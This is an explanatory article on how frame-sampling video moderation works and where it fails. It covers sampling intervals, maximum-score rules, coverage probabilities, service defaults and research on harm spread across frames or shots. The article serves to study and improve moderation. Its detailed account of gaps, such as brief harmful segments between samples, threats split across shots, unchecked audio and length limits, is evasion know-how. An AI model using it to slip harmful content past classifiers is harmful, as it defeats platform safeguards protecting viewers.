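# How video moderation that samples frames misses harm in brief segments, motion and sound

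## How software checks a video by looking at some of its frames

Video moderation means screening videos for material that a platform's rules or the law forbid, such as sexual content, graphic violence and extremist symbols. Sites that publish other people's videos can receive far more footage than their staff can watch, so software makes the first check and people review some of what it flags. Much of this software was developed from tools for checking photographs. It takes still images from a video, scores each one separately, and uses those scores to classify the whole video.

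A *sampled frame* is a still image taken from a video and passed to a checker. The *sampling interval* is the time between two successive sampled frames. A *per-frame checker* scores each sampled frame as if it were a separate photograph. It can pass a harmful video even if it judges every photograph correctly, because the harm may fall outside the frames it receives or may not be visible in any single frame. How much it can miss depends on the steps between upload and verdict, especially how the software chooses frames.

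### From upload to verdict

In 2024 Yelp, the American site for reviews of local businesses, described how it checked the videos that users post with their reviews. Its system may have changed since, but this sequence of steps is still common. A new upload first went to a matching service, which computed a similarity hash (a short fingerprint that is similar for near-identical files) and compared it with the hashes of videos Yelp had already removed. The system discarded matches automatically. The rest went to a neural network, and frame sampling began at this stage.

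Video compression formats store some frames whole and most of the others as changes from their neighbours, so the software must first decode the file to rebuild full images. It then picks some of those images and passes each to an image classifier, a model that returns a score for every category of forbidden content. Yelp built its video classifier on its existing photo classifier because the two tasks were so similar and this saved engineering and maintenance work. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also uses the same model for image and video moderation, according to its *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*.

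The software then combines the frame scores into one verdict. Yelp combined them into a single final score but did not publish the formula. Several current services do publish theirs, and they usually use the *maximum rule*, under which a video fails when its highest-scoring sampled frame exceeds a threshold. Mux, a video-hosting company, explains the rule in *Moderate a video*, the manual for its checking tool. The tool gives each sampled frame one score between 0 and 1 for sexual content and another for violence. By default, it flags the video if the highest sexual score exceeds 0.7 or the highest violence score exceeds 0.8, but customers can change these thresholds. For one category with frame scores s₁ to sₙ and threshold t, the tool flags the video if max(s₁, …, sₙ) > t.

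Suppose that a checker scores 60 frames, that one of them shows a killing and scores 0.95, and that the other 59 show a street and score 0.02 each. The average is below 0.04, which no usable threshold would catch, while the maximum is 0.95. Using the maximum as the video's score therefore suits harm that fills only a small part of a video, provided that at least one sampled frame shows it. However, one mistakenly high score is enough to flag a harmless video. The maximum also ignores how the frames relate to one another, since it is the same whatever order they come in.

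Other services also judge a video by its worst frame. Moderation API, a checking service for software developers, flags a video if any frame is flagged, according to its guide, *Analyze videos*. *Video Moderation*, from the chat and social-feed software company Stream, describes giving a video the strictest verdict that any of its frames received. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* documents a detector that rates how likely each frame is to contain sexual content, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and leaves the customer to combine the ratings. Cloudinary, which stores and delivers media for other websites, uses this detector. By default, it rejects a video if any frame rates "likely" or higher, according to its *Google AI Video Moderation*.

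Raising the threshold lowers the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless videos that a check flags, but raises the *miss rate*, the share of harmful videos that it passes. Hive, which sells moderation models, recommends in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* starting at 0.9 and adjusting the threshold to the platform's own material. Yelp tuned its thresholds to keep false alarms to a minimum while still catching harmful material, because wrongly removing videos drives users away and every false alarm takes up a human reviewer's time.

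Companies handle flagged videos differently. Yelp hid the video and sent it to its User Operations team, who either removed it for good or restored it. The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba sorts videos into risk levels, and Alibaba Cloud's *Video file moderation enhanced 2.0 API* advises customers to act directly on high-risk videos, send medium-risk ones to a person, and treat low-risk ones as clean unless catching everything matters more than the extra work. In all these arrangements, human reviewers correct false alarms far more readily than misses, because they see a video the software passed only if somebody reports it or the platform runs a separate audit.

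Human reviewers may also look at stills instead of watching the video. WebPurify (2025), a moderation company that combines software with human staff, described "storyboarding", in which its moderators scan a page of stills. The company uses it because it is faster and because disturbing footage is less upsetting to moderators as stills. Moderators can also play the video at two or three times normal speed and pause where something looks wrong. A reviewer who works only from a storyboard shares some of the software's limits, because stills have no movement or sound.

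Some services make a video available before they finish checking it. Stream publishes a video in its chat and feed products immediately and can change or remove the post when the analysis finishes, a few seconds to a few minutes later. Customers who want the video hidden until then must build that step themselves. Cloudinary also keeps a video available while its status is "pending", unless the customer has asked to block it.

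### Three ways of choosing frames

The simplest method is to take frames at a fixed interval from the beginning of the video to the end. Mux takes one every ten seconds by default, so a one-minute video yields six frames, at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. The number of frames, and therefore the cost, grows in proportion to the video's length.

Software can instead check a fixed number of frames per video. The customer sets the total and the software spreads that many frames across the video, so the interval between them is roughly the duration divided by the total. With 20 frames, a one-minute video gets a frame about every three seconds, a ten-minute video one about every 30 seconds, and an hour-long video one about every three minutes. Mux offers this method to customers who want a predictable cost per video. Alibaba Cloud's *Console for Video Moderation Enhanced Edition and Video Moderation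 2.0* also describes it, under the name "Fixed Total Frames", and gives 1,000 frames per video as an example. At that setting, a ten-minute video would get a frame every 0.6 seconds and a two-hour film one about every seven seconds.

Some services combine the two methods, so the advertised interval can mislead. Moderation API samples one frame per second by default, but it also has a default cap of ten frames per video, spread evenly over the whole length. The cap lowers the rate for any video longer than ten seconds, and a ten-minute video, the longest the service accepts, gets only about one frame per minute. Stream also starts from one frame per second and samples less often as videos get longer.

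The third method uses *keyframes*, frames that stand for a stretch of video. The word has two meanings. In compression, a keyframe is a frame stored whole, so software can extract it without rebuilding neighbouring frames. The encoder places these frames to suit compression and playback, regardless of what the pictures show. In video analysis, a keyframe is usually a frame that software picks after finding the cuts between camera shots. Shao (2024), in *The Power of Video Moderation of Azure AI Content Safety*, described Microsoft's moderation tool as scanning each keyframe for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, but did not say which kind of keyframe.

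Microsoft gives more detail about a newer product for general video analysis, Azure Content Understanding. Microsoft's *AudioVisual analysis* explains that the software spaces keyframes uniformly within each camera shot and takes at least one from every shot, even one shorter than a second. This is an advantage over sampling at a fixed interval, which can miss a short shot entirely. But it works only for shots that the software recognises, and Microsoft warns that its detector may miss gradual transitions. The spacing can also be uneven. Microsoft's sample output for a 42.5-second instructional video lists 19 keyframes, many about a second apart, with one gap of more than nine seconds.

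### Why services sample at all

A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames. Sampling one frame per second gives the checker 600 of them, or one in 30, and sampling one every five seconds gives it 120, or one in 150.

Services commonly charge by the frame, so checking fewer frames costs less. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction and Billing for Video Moderation Premium Edition and 2.0*, updated in March 2026, lists standard frame checks at $0.60 per thousand. At that rate, checking all 18,000 frames would cost $10.80, checking 600 would cost 36 cents, and checking 120 would cost about 7 cents. A platform with 100,000 such uploads a day would pay $1.08 million, $36,000 or $7,200 a day, respectively.

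Speed also matters because a platform wants to remove a harmful video before many people have seen it. Yelp gave this as its reason for sampling. It tested sampling techniques and frequencies to find the combination that needed the least computing time without making the classification worse, but it did not publish the rate it chose. AWS compared two ways of running its model on 200 videos and found that, when a customer extracts the frames and submits them as images, leaving more than five seconds between frames cuts processing time by a factor of six to ten.

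Most skipped frames are also nearly redundant. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart usually show the same people in almost the same positions, so a classifier will usually score them alike. Hive reports that sampling above its default of one frame per second does "not necessarily improve predictions". This remark carries some weight because Hive charges by the frame and has no obvious commercial reason to discourage customers from buying more. But Hive gives no figures, and its remark is about predictions in general, so it may not hold for the rare video whose harm lasts half a second.

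AWS's test does not settle that either. Its two methods were about equally accurate, but both sampled two frames per second. AWS calculated that sampling one frame per second would halve the cost of the image method, from $676.80 to $338.40 for the whole set, and cautioned that fewer frames could mean more missed content. It published no accuracy figure for the lower rate, so a platform that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose has to measure that on its own videos.

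### What current services document

Commercial services have different defaults, although sampling is commonly described as "one frame per second." The last column below shows the result of applying each documented setting to the same ten-minute video.

| Service | Documented sampling | Sampled frames in a 10-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | two per second | 1,200 |
| Hive | one per second, adjustable | 600 |
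| Alibaba Cloud | one per second, adjustable | 600 |
| WebPurify | one every 1, 5 or 10 seconds, by client | 600, 120 or 60 |
| Mux | one every 10 seconds; 5 seconds at the densest | 60 |
| Moderation API | one per second, up to 10 frames in all | 10 |
| Stream | one per second, thinned for longer videos | none (5-minute limit) |

The services that would check this video at all would look at between 10 and 1,200 of its frames. Most of these counts are defaults, and a cautious platform can pay to have more frames checked. WebPurify says the sampling rate depends on each client's budget and tolerance for risk.

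Some services also limit the length of the videos they check. Stream does not moderate images or speech in videos longer than five minutes or larger than 100 MB, so a platform that allows longer or larger uploads needs another way to check them. Moderation API returns an error for videos over ten minutes, so the platform at least knows that they were not checked.

AWS and Google Cloud, two of the largest cloud providers, leave the sampling rate out of their main instructions. AWS's figure of two frames per second comes from its undated comparison of the two methods. Its current developer guide, *Detecting inappropriate stored videos*, explains that the service returns labels with confidence scores and times, but gives no rate. Google Cloud doesn't state a rate either, though the frames in its example response are about a second apart. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Understanding video solutions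 (preview)*, which covers a general analysis product, gives a rate of about one frame per second and warns that the analyzer may miss rapid motion and events that last a single frame. The product also shrinks each sampled frame to 512 by 512 pixels, which can erase small text and distant objects, so it may miss harm even in the frames it samples.

For any of these services, the sampling rate is only part of what a moderator needs to know about a harmful video. The moderator also needs to know where the harm lies. It may be visible in a sampled frame or fall between two of them. It may appear only when several frames are considered together, or depend on their order or on movement that no still image records. It may also be in the sound, which image checks do not cover.

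## Harmful segments shorter than the interval between samples

Suppose a ten-minute video of a street market shows a stabbing for two seconds. A service samples one frame every five seconds, and the sampled frames on either side of the stabbing show only the market. This is a *sampling miss*, because an ordinary per-frame checker would have recognised the harm but received no frame that showed it. If the checker had received a harmful frame and scored it too low, that would be a *recognition error*.

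Sampling more frames, or placing them better, can prevent a sampling miss, but improving the classifier can't, because the harmful frames never reach it. A moderator who finds a harmful video that passed a check can test whether sampling caused the miss by running the same classifier on every frame. If a frame from the harmful segment now exceeds the threshold, sampling was at fault. If none does, either the classifier can't recognise this harm or no single frame shows it. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) uses a dense check of 97 frames per clip to separate these cases. Checking every frame does not remove all misses. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) raised an image moderator's rate from 1 to 16 frames per second on AI-generated clips that ran at 16, and the average number of harmful frames that reached viewers fell only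 from 14.2 to 9.4.

### The chance that a sampled frame falls in the segment

Let D be the sampling interval and d the length of the harmful segment, both in seconds. Assume that the segment is equally likely to start at any point relative to the sampled frames. The wait from the start of the segment to the next sampled frame is then equally likely to have any value from 0 to D, and a sampled frame falls inside the segment if that wait is shorter than d. When d is less than D, this happens with probability d/D. When d is at least D, it always happens, because the gap between two sampled frames is too short to contain the whole segment. Both cases fit in one formula:

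chance of at least one sampled frame in the segment = min(1, d/D)

When the software samples a frame every five seconds, the chance that one falls within a two-second segment is 2/5, or 40%, so the software misses six in ten such segments. If it samples 32 frames from an hour-long video, the interval is 3,600/32 = 112.5 seconds. A ten-second segment gives a viewer ample time to understand what is happening, but the chance that a sampled frame falls within it is 10/112.5, or about 9%.

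The table applies the formula to several intervals, including the one-minute interval that results when a service spreads ten frames over a ten-minute video.

| Sampling interval | Half-second segment | 2-second segment | 10-second segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 second | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17% |
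| 112.5 seconds | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

These figures are for a single segment. If a video contains three separate two-second segments at unrelated positions, sampling every five seconds catches at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The formula ignores the ends of the video, which makes it slightly inaccurate when there are few frames. In a one-minute video sampled every five seconds from the first frame, the exact chance of catching a two-second segment is 38% rather than the 40% the formula gives.

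Cao and colleagues express the same limit in frames. A check that samples k of a video's N frames includes a frame from a burst of d frames with probability at most kd/N. The sampling interval is N/k frames, so this bound is again the length of the segment divided by the interval. Each sampled frame has roughly a d/N chance of falling in the burst, and these chances add up to kd/N only if no two sampled frames can land in the same burst, as when they are evenly spaced at an interval longer than the burst. The probability is lower when sampled frames are bunched closely enough for two to land in the same burst.

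The limit applies to software that chooses frames without looking at what they show. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such sampling. The team, most of whom worked at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, inserted unrelated pictures into 8,000 videos of under 30 seconds and sampled one frame every two seconds. In two of the four sets of videos, the inserted picture typically lasted five to seven frames at 24 frames per second, for which the formula gives 10% to 15%. Regular sampling caught the picture in 11.2% of the videos in each of these sets. In another set, with insertions of about a tenth of a second, the formula gives 5% but the measured rate was 10%. Such brief segments do occur in practice, since the team modelled its insertions on flashes of a few frames that it had seen in TikTok's moderation data, but it did not publish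 how common they are.

Zhao and colleagues also tested regular sampling on two collections of real videos showing crime and violence. They sampled one frame every ten seconds, the default interval of Mux's tool. The events that annotators had marked in these videos were much longer than the inserted flashes, but 39% of the events contained no sampled frame. In 57% of the videos, every marked event contained at least one sampled frame. Under the maximum rule, one recognised frame is enough to flag a whole video, so at most 43% of these videos would have passed because of sampling alone.

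### Adding recognition errors

The calculation so far assumes that the checker catches every sampled harmful frame. Let r be its recall, the share of these frames that it scores above the threshold. A segment shorter than the interval can contain at most one sampled frame, so the chance of flagging the video is r × d/D. With 80% recall, the chance for the two-second segment at a five-second interval is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%.

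The check therefore passes 68 of 100 such videos, 60 because no sampled frame falls in the harmful segment and eight because the classifier fails to recognize the harm. A perfect classifier would recover only those eight. With the same classifier, halving the interval from five seconds to 2.5 would raise the chance of sampling the segment from 40% to 80% and the chance of flagging the video from 32% to 64%. At an interval of one second, at least one sampled frame would always fall in the segment, so every remaining miss would be a recognition error.

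Longer segments give the checker more than one chance to recognise harm. Sampling every five seconds takes two frames from a ten-second segment, and if the checker's errors on them were independent, it would recognise at least one with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because two frames of the same scene share lighting, camera angle and picture quality, so a checker that fails on one will often fail on the other. If the errors always coincided, the chance would stay at 80%. The true figure lies between 80% and 96%, and a platform has to measure it on its own videos.

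### When the only sampled frame shows a transition

The two failures are harder to tell apart when a harmful shot fades in and out and the only sampled frame falls within the fade. That frame may show a blurred mixture of the harmful shot and the harmless one next to it. It was sampled during the harmful segment, but it contains very little for the checker to recognise.

Zhao and colleagues count a hit whenever a sampled frame falls within the inserted segment, even if the picture is only partly visible. In one of their sets, the inserted picture slid into view and out again, and one sampling method scored a hit in 94% of these videos. A video-language model (a language model that accepts video) then received the sampled frames and had to pick the picture's subject from four options. It was right in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The team's examples include sampled frames that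 showed too little of the picture for reliable recognition, but this doesn't explain all of the errors, because the wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one.

The definition of a sampling miss can settle such cases if "harmful frame" means a frame in which a person could see the harm when viewing it as a still photograph. If the fade has made the harm unrecognisable to a person and the checker flags the clear frames nearby, the failure is a sampling miss. If a person could still see the harm in the faded frame, the checker received a harmful frame and the failure is a recognition error, even though denser sampling would also have prevented it.

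d should therefore be the time the harm is visible, which can be shorter than the time between two cuts in an editing program. Suppose that a two-second shot spends half a second fading in and half a second fading out, so it is clear for only one second. At a five-second interval, the chance of sampling a useful frame is then 20%, rather than the 40% calculated from the full two seconds. However, a moderator has to avoid counting the effect of unclear frames twice. If the 80% recall was measured on frames drawn at random from whole segments, unclear frames have already lowered it, and d should be the full two seconds. d should be one second only if the recall was measured on clear stills.

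### Regular, random and shifted sampling

A service could also choose its frames at random times. In a video of length L, one random frame misses a segment of length d with probability 1 − d/L. If the software draws N frames independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − d/L)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − d/L)^N

Random sampling is somewhat less likely to hit a short segment than a regular grid with the same number of frames. In a one-minute video, 12 random frames have a 33% chance of hitting a two-second segment, compared with 40% for a frame every five seconds. The difference grows with the length of the segment. A grid with a five-second interval always hits a five-second segment, while 12 random frames hit it only 65% of the time, because they sometimes fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The choice hardly matters when frames are very sparse.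 For the ten-second segment in an hour-long video, 32 random frames have an 8.5% chance and a regular grid has an 8.9% chance.

Random sampling does have one advantage. The software picks the frames at random, so the chance of a hit applies to nearly any segment, wherever it lies. A fixed grid that always begins at the first frame has no such randomness, so running it again on the same file produces the same frames and the same result. For a fixed grid, the figure of 40% is therefore an average over many videos, and it is accurate only if harmful segments fall at random relative to the grid.

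A random starting offset combines the two methods. The software picks a random starting time between 0 and D, then takes frames at the regular interval D. With a five-second interval, every two-second segment has a 40% chance of containing a sampled frame, apart from small effects at the ends of the video, and a second check with a new offset can find what the first one missed. But the offset does not raise the average chance or shorten the gaps between frames. Halving the interval is also a better use of extra frames than repeating the check. Two passes with independent offsets have a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of sampling the segment, whereas a single pass at half the interval uses the same number of frames and has an 80% chance.

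### Frame rates and decision rules on Douyin and Kwai

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling rates and decision rules on videos from Douyin and Kwai, two of China's largest short-video platforms. The researchers labelled 3,510 videos by hand. Half were harmless and half were potentially harmful to teenagers, with material that ranged from sexualised images of minors to dangerous stunts and recruitment into scams. The researchers trained a classifier on 3,160 of the videos and tested it on the other 350. The reported percentages correspond to a test set of 175 harmful and 175 harmless videos.

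The classifier was a fine-tuned video-language model that took as input the sampled frames, the video's title, a transcript of its speech and any on-screen text. The team ran it on each video at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 frame per second, or one frame about every 3.3, 2, 1.4 and 1 seconds. They then compared three rules: use only the result at 0.5 frames per second, take the majority result of the four runs, or flag the video if any run classified it as harmful. They applied each rule to the first 10, 20 and 30 seconds of the videos.

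| Part checked | Rule | Harmful videos flagged | False-alarm rate | Processing time per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | 0.5 frames per second alone | 91.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 s |
| First 10 seconds | majority of four runs | 91.4% | 4.6% | 5.4 s |
| First 10 seconds | any of four runs | 96.6% | 8.0% | 5.4 s |
| First 30 seconds | 0.5 frames per second alone | 92.0% | 4.6% | 1.8 s |
| First 30 seconds | majority of four runs | 90.9% | 4.6% | 8.3 s |
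| First 30 seconds | any of four runs | 94.9% | 6.3% | 8.3 s |

On the first ten seconds, flagging a video if any of the four runs judged it harmful caught 169 of the 175 harmful videos, nine more than the single run. It also flagged 14 harmless videos, compared with eight for the single run. The majority rule took almost five times as long as the single run and caught no more harmful videos, possibly because brief harm appears in only one of the four sets of frames, so the run that found it was outvoted by the other three.

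The any-run rule's trade-off of nine extra catches for six extra false alarms would be worse in a real feed, where far fewer than half of the videos are harmful, as they were in the test. Zhou and colleagues estimated that 6.1% of the videos recommended to their simulated teenage accounts were harmful. If the test rates held there, the single run would flag about 56 of the 61 harmful videos in every 1,000, along with 43 harmless ones. The any-run rule would flag about 59 harmful videos and 75 harmless ones, giving reviewers roughly ten more false alarms for each additional harmful video caught.

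The comparison does not show how many of the misses were caused by sampling. The team published no separate results for 0.3, 0.7 or 1 frame per second, so the effect of the rate alone is unknown. Four runs also give a model four chances to classify a borderline video differently, even if every set of frames shows the harm. In some videos, the title or speech may have revealed the harm regardless of which frames were sampled. Checking 30 seconds instead of ten changed the single run's result by only one harmful video, which suggests that the harm in this collection was usually evident early on or present throughout. The results may therefore not apply to videos with a brief harmful segment inserted late.

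The team chose the single run on the first ten seconds for its large-scale measurements because it was fast and almost as accurate as the slower options. That choice suits a survey of how much harmful material a feed contains. If a platform used it as its only visual check, however, it would miss any segment that began after the tenth second, and the coverage formula would apply only to those first ten seconds.

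### The clip in children's videos on YouTube

In the summer of 2018, a mother put on a cartoon from the YouTube Kids app to distract her son while she treated his nosebleed. Four minutes and 45 seconds into the video, according to the television station ABC13, a man walked onto the screen and gave instructions for self-harm. The mother told Free Hess, a paediatrician in Florida who wrote a parenting blog. Hess wrote in a post, quoted in WSB-TV's *Mom finds videos on YouTube Kids containing suicide tips*, that she and other parents reported the video and that YouTube Kids removed it a week later.

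In February 2019 Hess found the scene again, on YouTube's main site. She recorded the video and reported it, and it was taken down. Another version appeared on 12 February and drew more than 1,000 views before its removal, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Pediatrician exposes suicide tips hidden in videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids* (2019), which carried the Washington Post's reporting. By then, somebody had edited the scene into several videos based on Splatoon, a Nintendo game popular with children. CBS News' *YouTube Put On The Defensive After Doctor Finds Suicide Tips* also described a gaming video with the clip edited in, which was on both YouTube and YouTube Kids.

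A parent found the first copy because she happened to be watching with her child when the harmful segment played. YouTube told the Washington Post that it relied on both user reports and "smart detection technology" to flag such videos for its reviewers. It told ABC News, in a statement carried by Good Morning America, that staff reviewed flagged videos around the clock. YouTube did not explain in either statement why its automated checks had not stopped these videos.

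A sampling miss is one possible explanation, but nobody outside YouTube can confirm it. The statements didn't include a sampling rate, and the news reports didn't include the clip's exact length, so the coverage formula can't be applied. Alternatively, the software may have flagged a copy that no reviewer reached in time, or sampled the clip and scored it as harmless. The man held no real weapon, and much of the harm was in what he said, so a still frame might have looked like any other man talking to a camera.

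## Harm that appears only when several frames are taken together

Suppose a checker judges every frame of a silent video separately. The video shows four title cards, which read "Sam", "talked to the police", "tomorrow" and "he pays for it". No card breaks a rule by itself, but together they threaten a named person for going to the police.

A threat can also be split between shots. For example, one shot shows a shopkeeper's face and name, and another, a minute later, shows someone loading a pistol beside a note that reads "Friday, closing time". A platform that allows guns on screen would have no reason to remove either shot alone, but a viewer who has seen both knows that the shopkeeper is the target.

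In *combined-frame harm*, no single frame breaks a rule, but the frames together do, whatever order they come in. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which every part of a video is harmless but some combination of two or more parts is harmful. The parts can be whole scenes, or the picture and the sound, and their order may matter. The researchers showed AI-generated videos of this kind to 20 people. Those who watched the full videos judged 96% of the ones with harm spread across scenes to be harmful. A separate group, which saw only isolated parts in shuffled order, judged 2.5% to be harmful. For real videos from social media, the figures were 94% and 6%. Because the second group saw the parts both separately and out of order, the study doesn't show which of the two changes hid the harm.

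Some platform rules already require this kind of combination. Under its *Violence and incitement* policy, Meta removes a coded statement as a veiled threat only if it finds both a threat signal and a contextual signal. In *UK Drill Music* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to make clear that such removals need one primary and one secondary signal.

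### Scoring frames one at a time or as a set

The maximum rule flags a video only if at least one frame's score reaches the threshold, so it misses harm that appears only when frames are combined, however many frames it checks. A threshold low enough to flag the four title cards would also flag harmless videos whose captions score just as high.

A model that reads the frames as a set returns one score for all of them, g(f₁, …, fₙ). This score can be high even when every frame would score low alone, because it can depend on a name in one frame and a threat in another. Still images with text pose the same problem. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduced a benchmark of pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together.

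Reading frames as a set still depends on sampling, because the sample has to include every frame that the harm needs. Suppose that m title cards follow one another directly, that each lasts d seconds, and that the sampling interval D is at least d. The chance that a regular grid takes a frame from every card is:

max(0, m × d/D − (m − 1))

When the sampling interval is longer than the time each card is shown, each sampled frame falls later within its card than the previous one did, by the difference between the two. The software therefore samples every card only if it samples the first one early enough. With four two-second cards and an interval of 2.5 seconds, the chance of sampling any given card is 80%, but the chance of sampling all four is 20%. With a five-second interval, the chance of sampling all four is zero. With an interval of two seconds or less, the software always samples every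 card.

When the necessary shots are far apart and at unrelated positions, the chance of sampling all of them is the product of their individual chances. If the shopkeeper and the pistol each appear for two seconds, sampling one frame every five seconds has a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance of capturing both. Denser sampling would help a model that takes the frames together as input, but it would not help the maximum rule detect this harm, because that rule scores each frame separately.

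### What happens when the title cards are shuffled

In a different order, the four cards might read "tomorrow", "he pays for it", "Sam", "talked to the police". The grammar is worse, but a reader can recover the threat from any of the 24 possible orders. Similarly, the shopkeeper is still the target if the pistol appears first.

Some sequences of text cards change meaning when the cards are reordered. "Hurt", "Sam", "do not", "wait" calls for an attack, while "do not", "hurt", "Sam", "wait" calls for restraint. Both videos contain the same cards, so a model that ignores order must give them the same verdict. Harm that depends on order therefore needs a different remedy than harm that doesn't.

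When harmless frames combine into a harmful video, the harm lies in some relation between them, which need not be their order. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* wrongly concludes that all such compositional harm is order-dependent "by construction" because each frame is innocuous alone. The paper soundly proves that order-blind checkers, which give the same verdict however the frames are arranged, cannot separate a harmful video from its harmless shuffle. But the proof does not cover the threat to Sam, which is harmful in every order.

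The test separates three causes of a miss:

| Why the video passed | Scoring every frame separately | Reading all frames in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling miss | can catch it | can catch it |
| Combined-frame harm | cannot catch it | can catch it |
| Order-dependent harm | cannot catch it | cannot tell it from a harmless video with the same frames |

### How VSG-Safe links people and objects across frames

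*VSG-Safe*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, describes a checker for AI-generated videos that explicitly combines evidence from several frames. It turns the video into a *scene graph*, a network with people and objects as nodes and the relations between them as arrows. In the paper's main example, the camera moves from a person with a knife, to the knife, to a second person. No single frame shows both people, so the checker must infer the threat from several frames.

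The software first outlines every person and object in each frame and compares them with those it has already found. It gives a close enough match the same identity number, so it can follow someone who leaves the picture and returns after a cut. A vision-language model then labels each person or object with attributes such as "bloody" or "metal".

Next, another network compares these figures over the whole video, selects pairs that are likely to be related and labels the relation, for example "hold" or "aim". The two figures in a pair can appear in different frames. The network also pairs each figure with itself, to record what people do to themselves. The graph grows as the video proceeds, keeping earlier entries and updating them when something changes.

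Finally, a classifier processes the graph through two channels, one for attributes and one for relations. It computes a weight g between 0 and 1, combines the channels as g × relations + (1 − g) × attributes, and labels the video harmful or harmless. In the knife example, the relations link the first person to the knife and the knife to the second person. The classifier can treat the two links together as a threat, even though neither would be a threat alone.

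The team generated 540 videos and kept 340, half of them harmful, in seven categories that included armed threats, harassment and self-harm. It sorted the videos by how much of each one a viewer must see to judge whether it is harmful. One frame is enough for a "camera shot", a "continuous take" requires neighbouring frames, and a "discontinuous take" requires frames from separate shots with unrelated material between them. Discontinuous takes are the closest of the three to harm that appears only when several frames are taken together.

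The comparison covered seven existing checkers. Q16 and MHSC score each image separately. NSFW JS detects sexual content and the ViViT-based tool detects violence, so both are at a disadvantage on the other categories. CI is a commercial service from the Chinese company Tencent. UGCG-Guard and Qwen-VL use vision-language models. The table shows miss rates calculated from each checker's recall.

| Checker | Camera shot | Continuous take | Discontinuous take |
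|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 15.6% | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| MHSC | 13.0% | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| NSFW JS | 51.5% | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| ViViT-based tool | 67.6% | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| CI | 18.9% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| UGCG-Guard | 0.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 2.7% | 16.7% | 35.2% |
| VSG-Safe | 0.0% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

MHSC missed about one in eight harmful videos when a single frame was enough and more than nine in ten when the evidence lay in separate shots. UGCG-Guard missed few videos of any kind, but it raised so many false alarms that its accuracy on discontinuous takes was only 51%. Over the whole collection, VSG-Safe reached an F1 score of 97.6%, almost 43 points above the average of the other checkers. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged videos that are harmful.)

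Removing the relations between figures from the graph cut accuracy by 36 points, compared with 17 for removing the attributes. The type of classifier mattered less. GPT-4o reached 99.4% accuracy when given the same graphs as text, slightly above the 97.6% of VSG-Safe's own, much smaller classifier.

These results probably overstate VSG-Safe's advantage on ordinary uploads. Zhang and colleagues retrained parts of their system for generated video but used existing versions of the other checkers. Q16 flagged 28% of the harmful discontinuous takes, so some of them may have contained a frame that looked harmful on its own. Because VSG-Safe encodes the order of frames when it predicts relations, its gains cannot be credited entirely to reading frames as a set.

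VSG-Safe's F1 score fell to 78.5% on UGVD, an older public collection of blurry generated clips of about 16 frames each, though the best alternative scored only 63.7%. On two collections of real pornographic and violent videos, VSG-Safe's accuracy was above 97%, but Qwen-VL came within 1.3 points on both. Neither collection was designed to test harm spread across shots, so VSG-Safe's largest advantage remains untested on real uploads.

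The errors the team describes begin with the graph. If the software overlooks a small object, no later step can recover the object's relations. The software also occasionally mistook a remote control for a gun pointed at somebody.

### Models that receive all the frames and still miss the harm

Wang and colleagues found that general video-language models usually miss harm that appears only when frames are combined, although these models also receive their sampled frames together and could in principle catch it without a scene graph. They tested more than 30 models on generated videos and counted a detection only if both the verdict and the explanation were correct. With a general moderation prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18% of the videos whose harm lay across scenes, and GPT-5.4 caught 11%. Providing definitions of the forbidden categories raised these figures to 44% and 15%. Both models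 recognised at least 97% of the harmless videos, so the low figures do not reflect random guessing.

The problem also appeared in 128 real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Again given the definitions, Gemini caught 35% of them and GPT-5.4 caught 19%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

In a test with three models, accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames per video, but going from eight to 64 changed it by at most 1.7 points. The clips were short, so eight frames probably covered most of the scenes. Eight frames from a ten-minute upload could easily miss a necessary shot. Further training on videos with this kind of harm helped much more than adding frames beyond eight, raising detection by over 60 points for the strongest models the team trained. However, the collection includes both stories that unfold in sequence and contrasts that would still be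 clear if the frames were shuffled, and the team did not report results for the two separately.

In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also improved a model without giving it more frames. They collected 7,110 real short videos, many with harm that is implied rather than shown, and took 60 evenly spaced frames from each. A standard model that received these frames and a transcript classified 74% of the test videos correctly. The same model reached 91% when it also received descriptions of emotion and background sounds and worked in two rounds. It first chose a likely category of harm, then checked the video against that category's rules. Some of the gain may have come from the sound.

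### What HarmVideoBench measures

In *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out at which stage a model's understanding fails. They collected 1,379 harmful videos from earlier research collections, YouTube and Bilibili, with an average length of 92 seconds. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each video, 4,137 in total. "Observable Evidence" questions are about what is directly visible or audible, such as an assault or a slogan. "Clip-Internal Meaning" questions are about what the video communicates, such as mockery that emerges from the narration and the editing. "Beyond-Clip Reasoning" questions require knowledge from outside the video, such as knowing that a gesture is hateful in a particular community.

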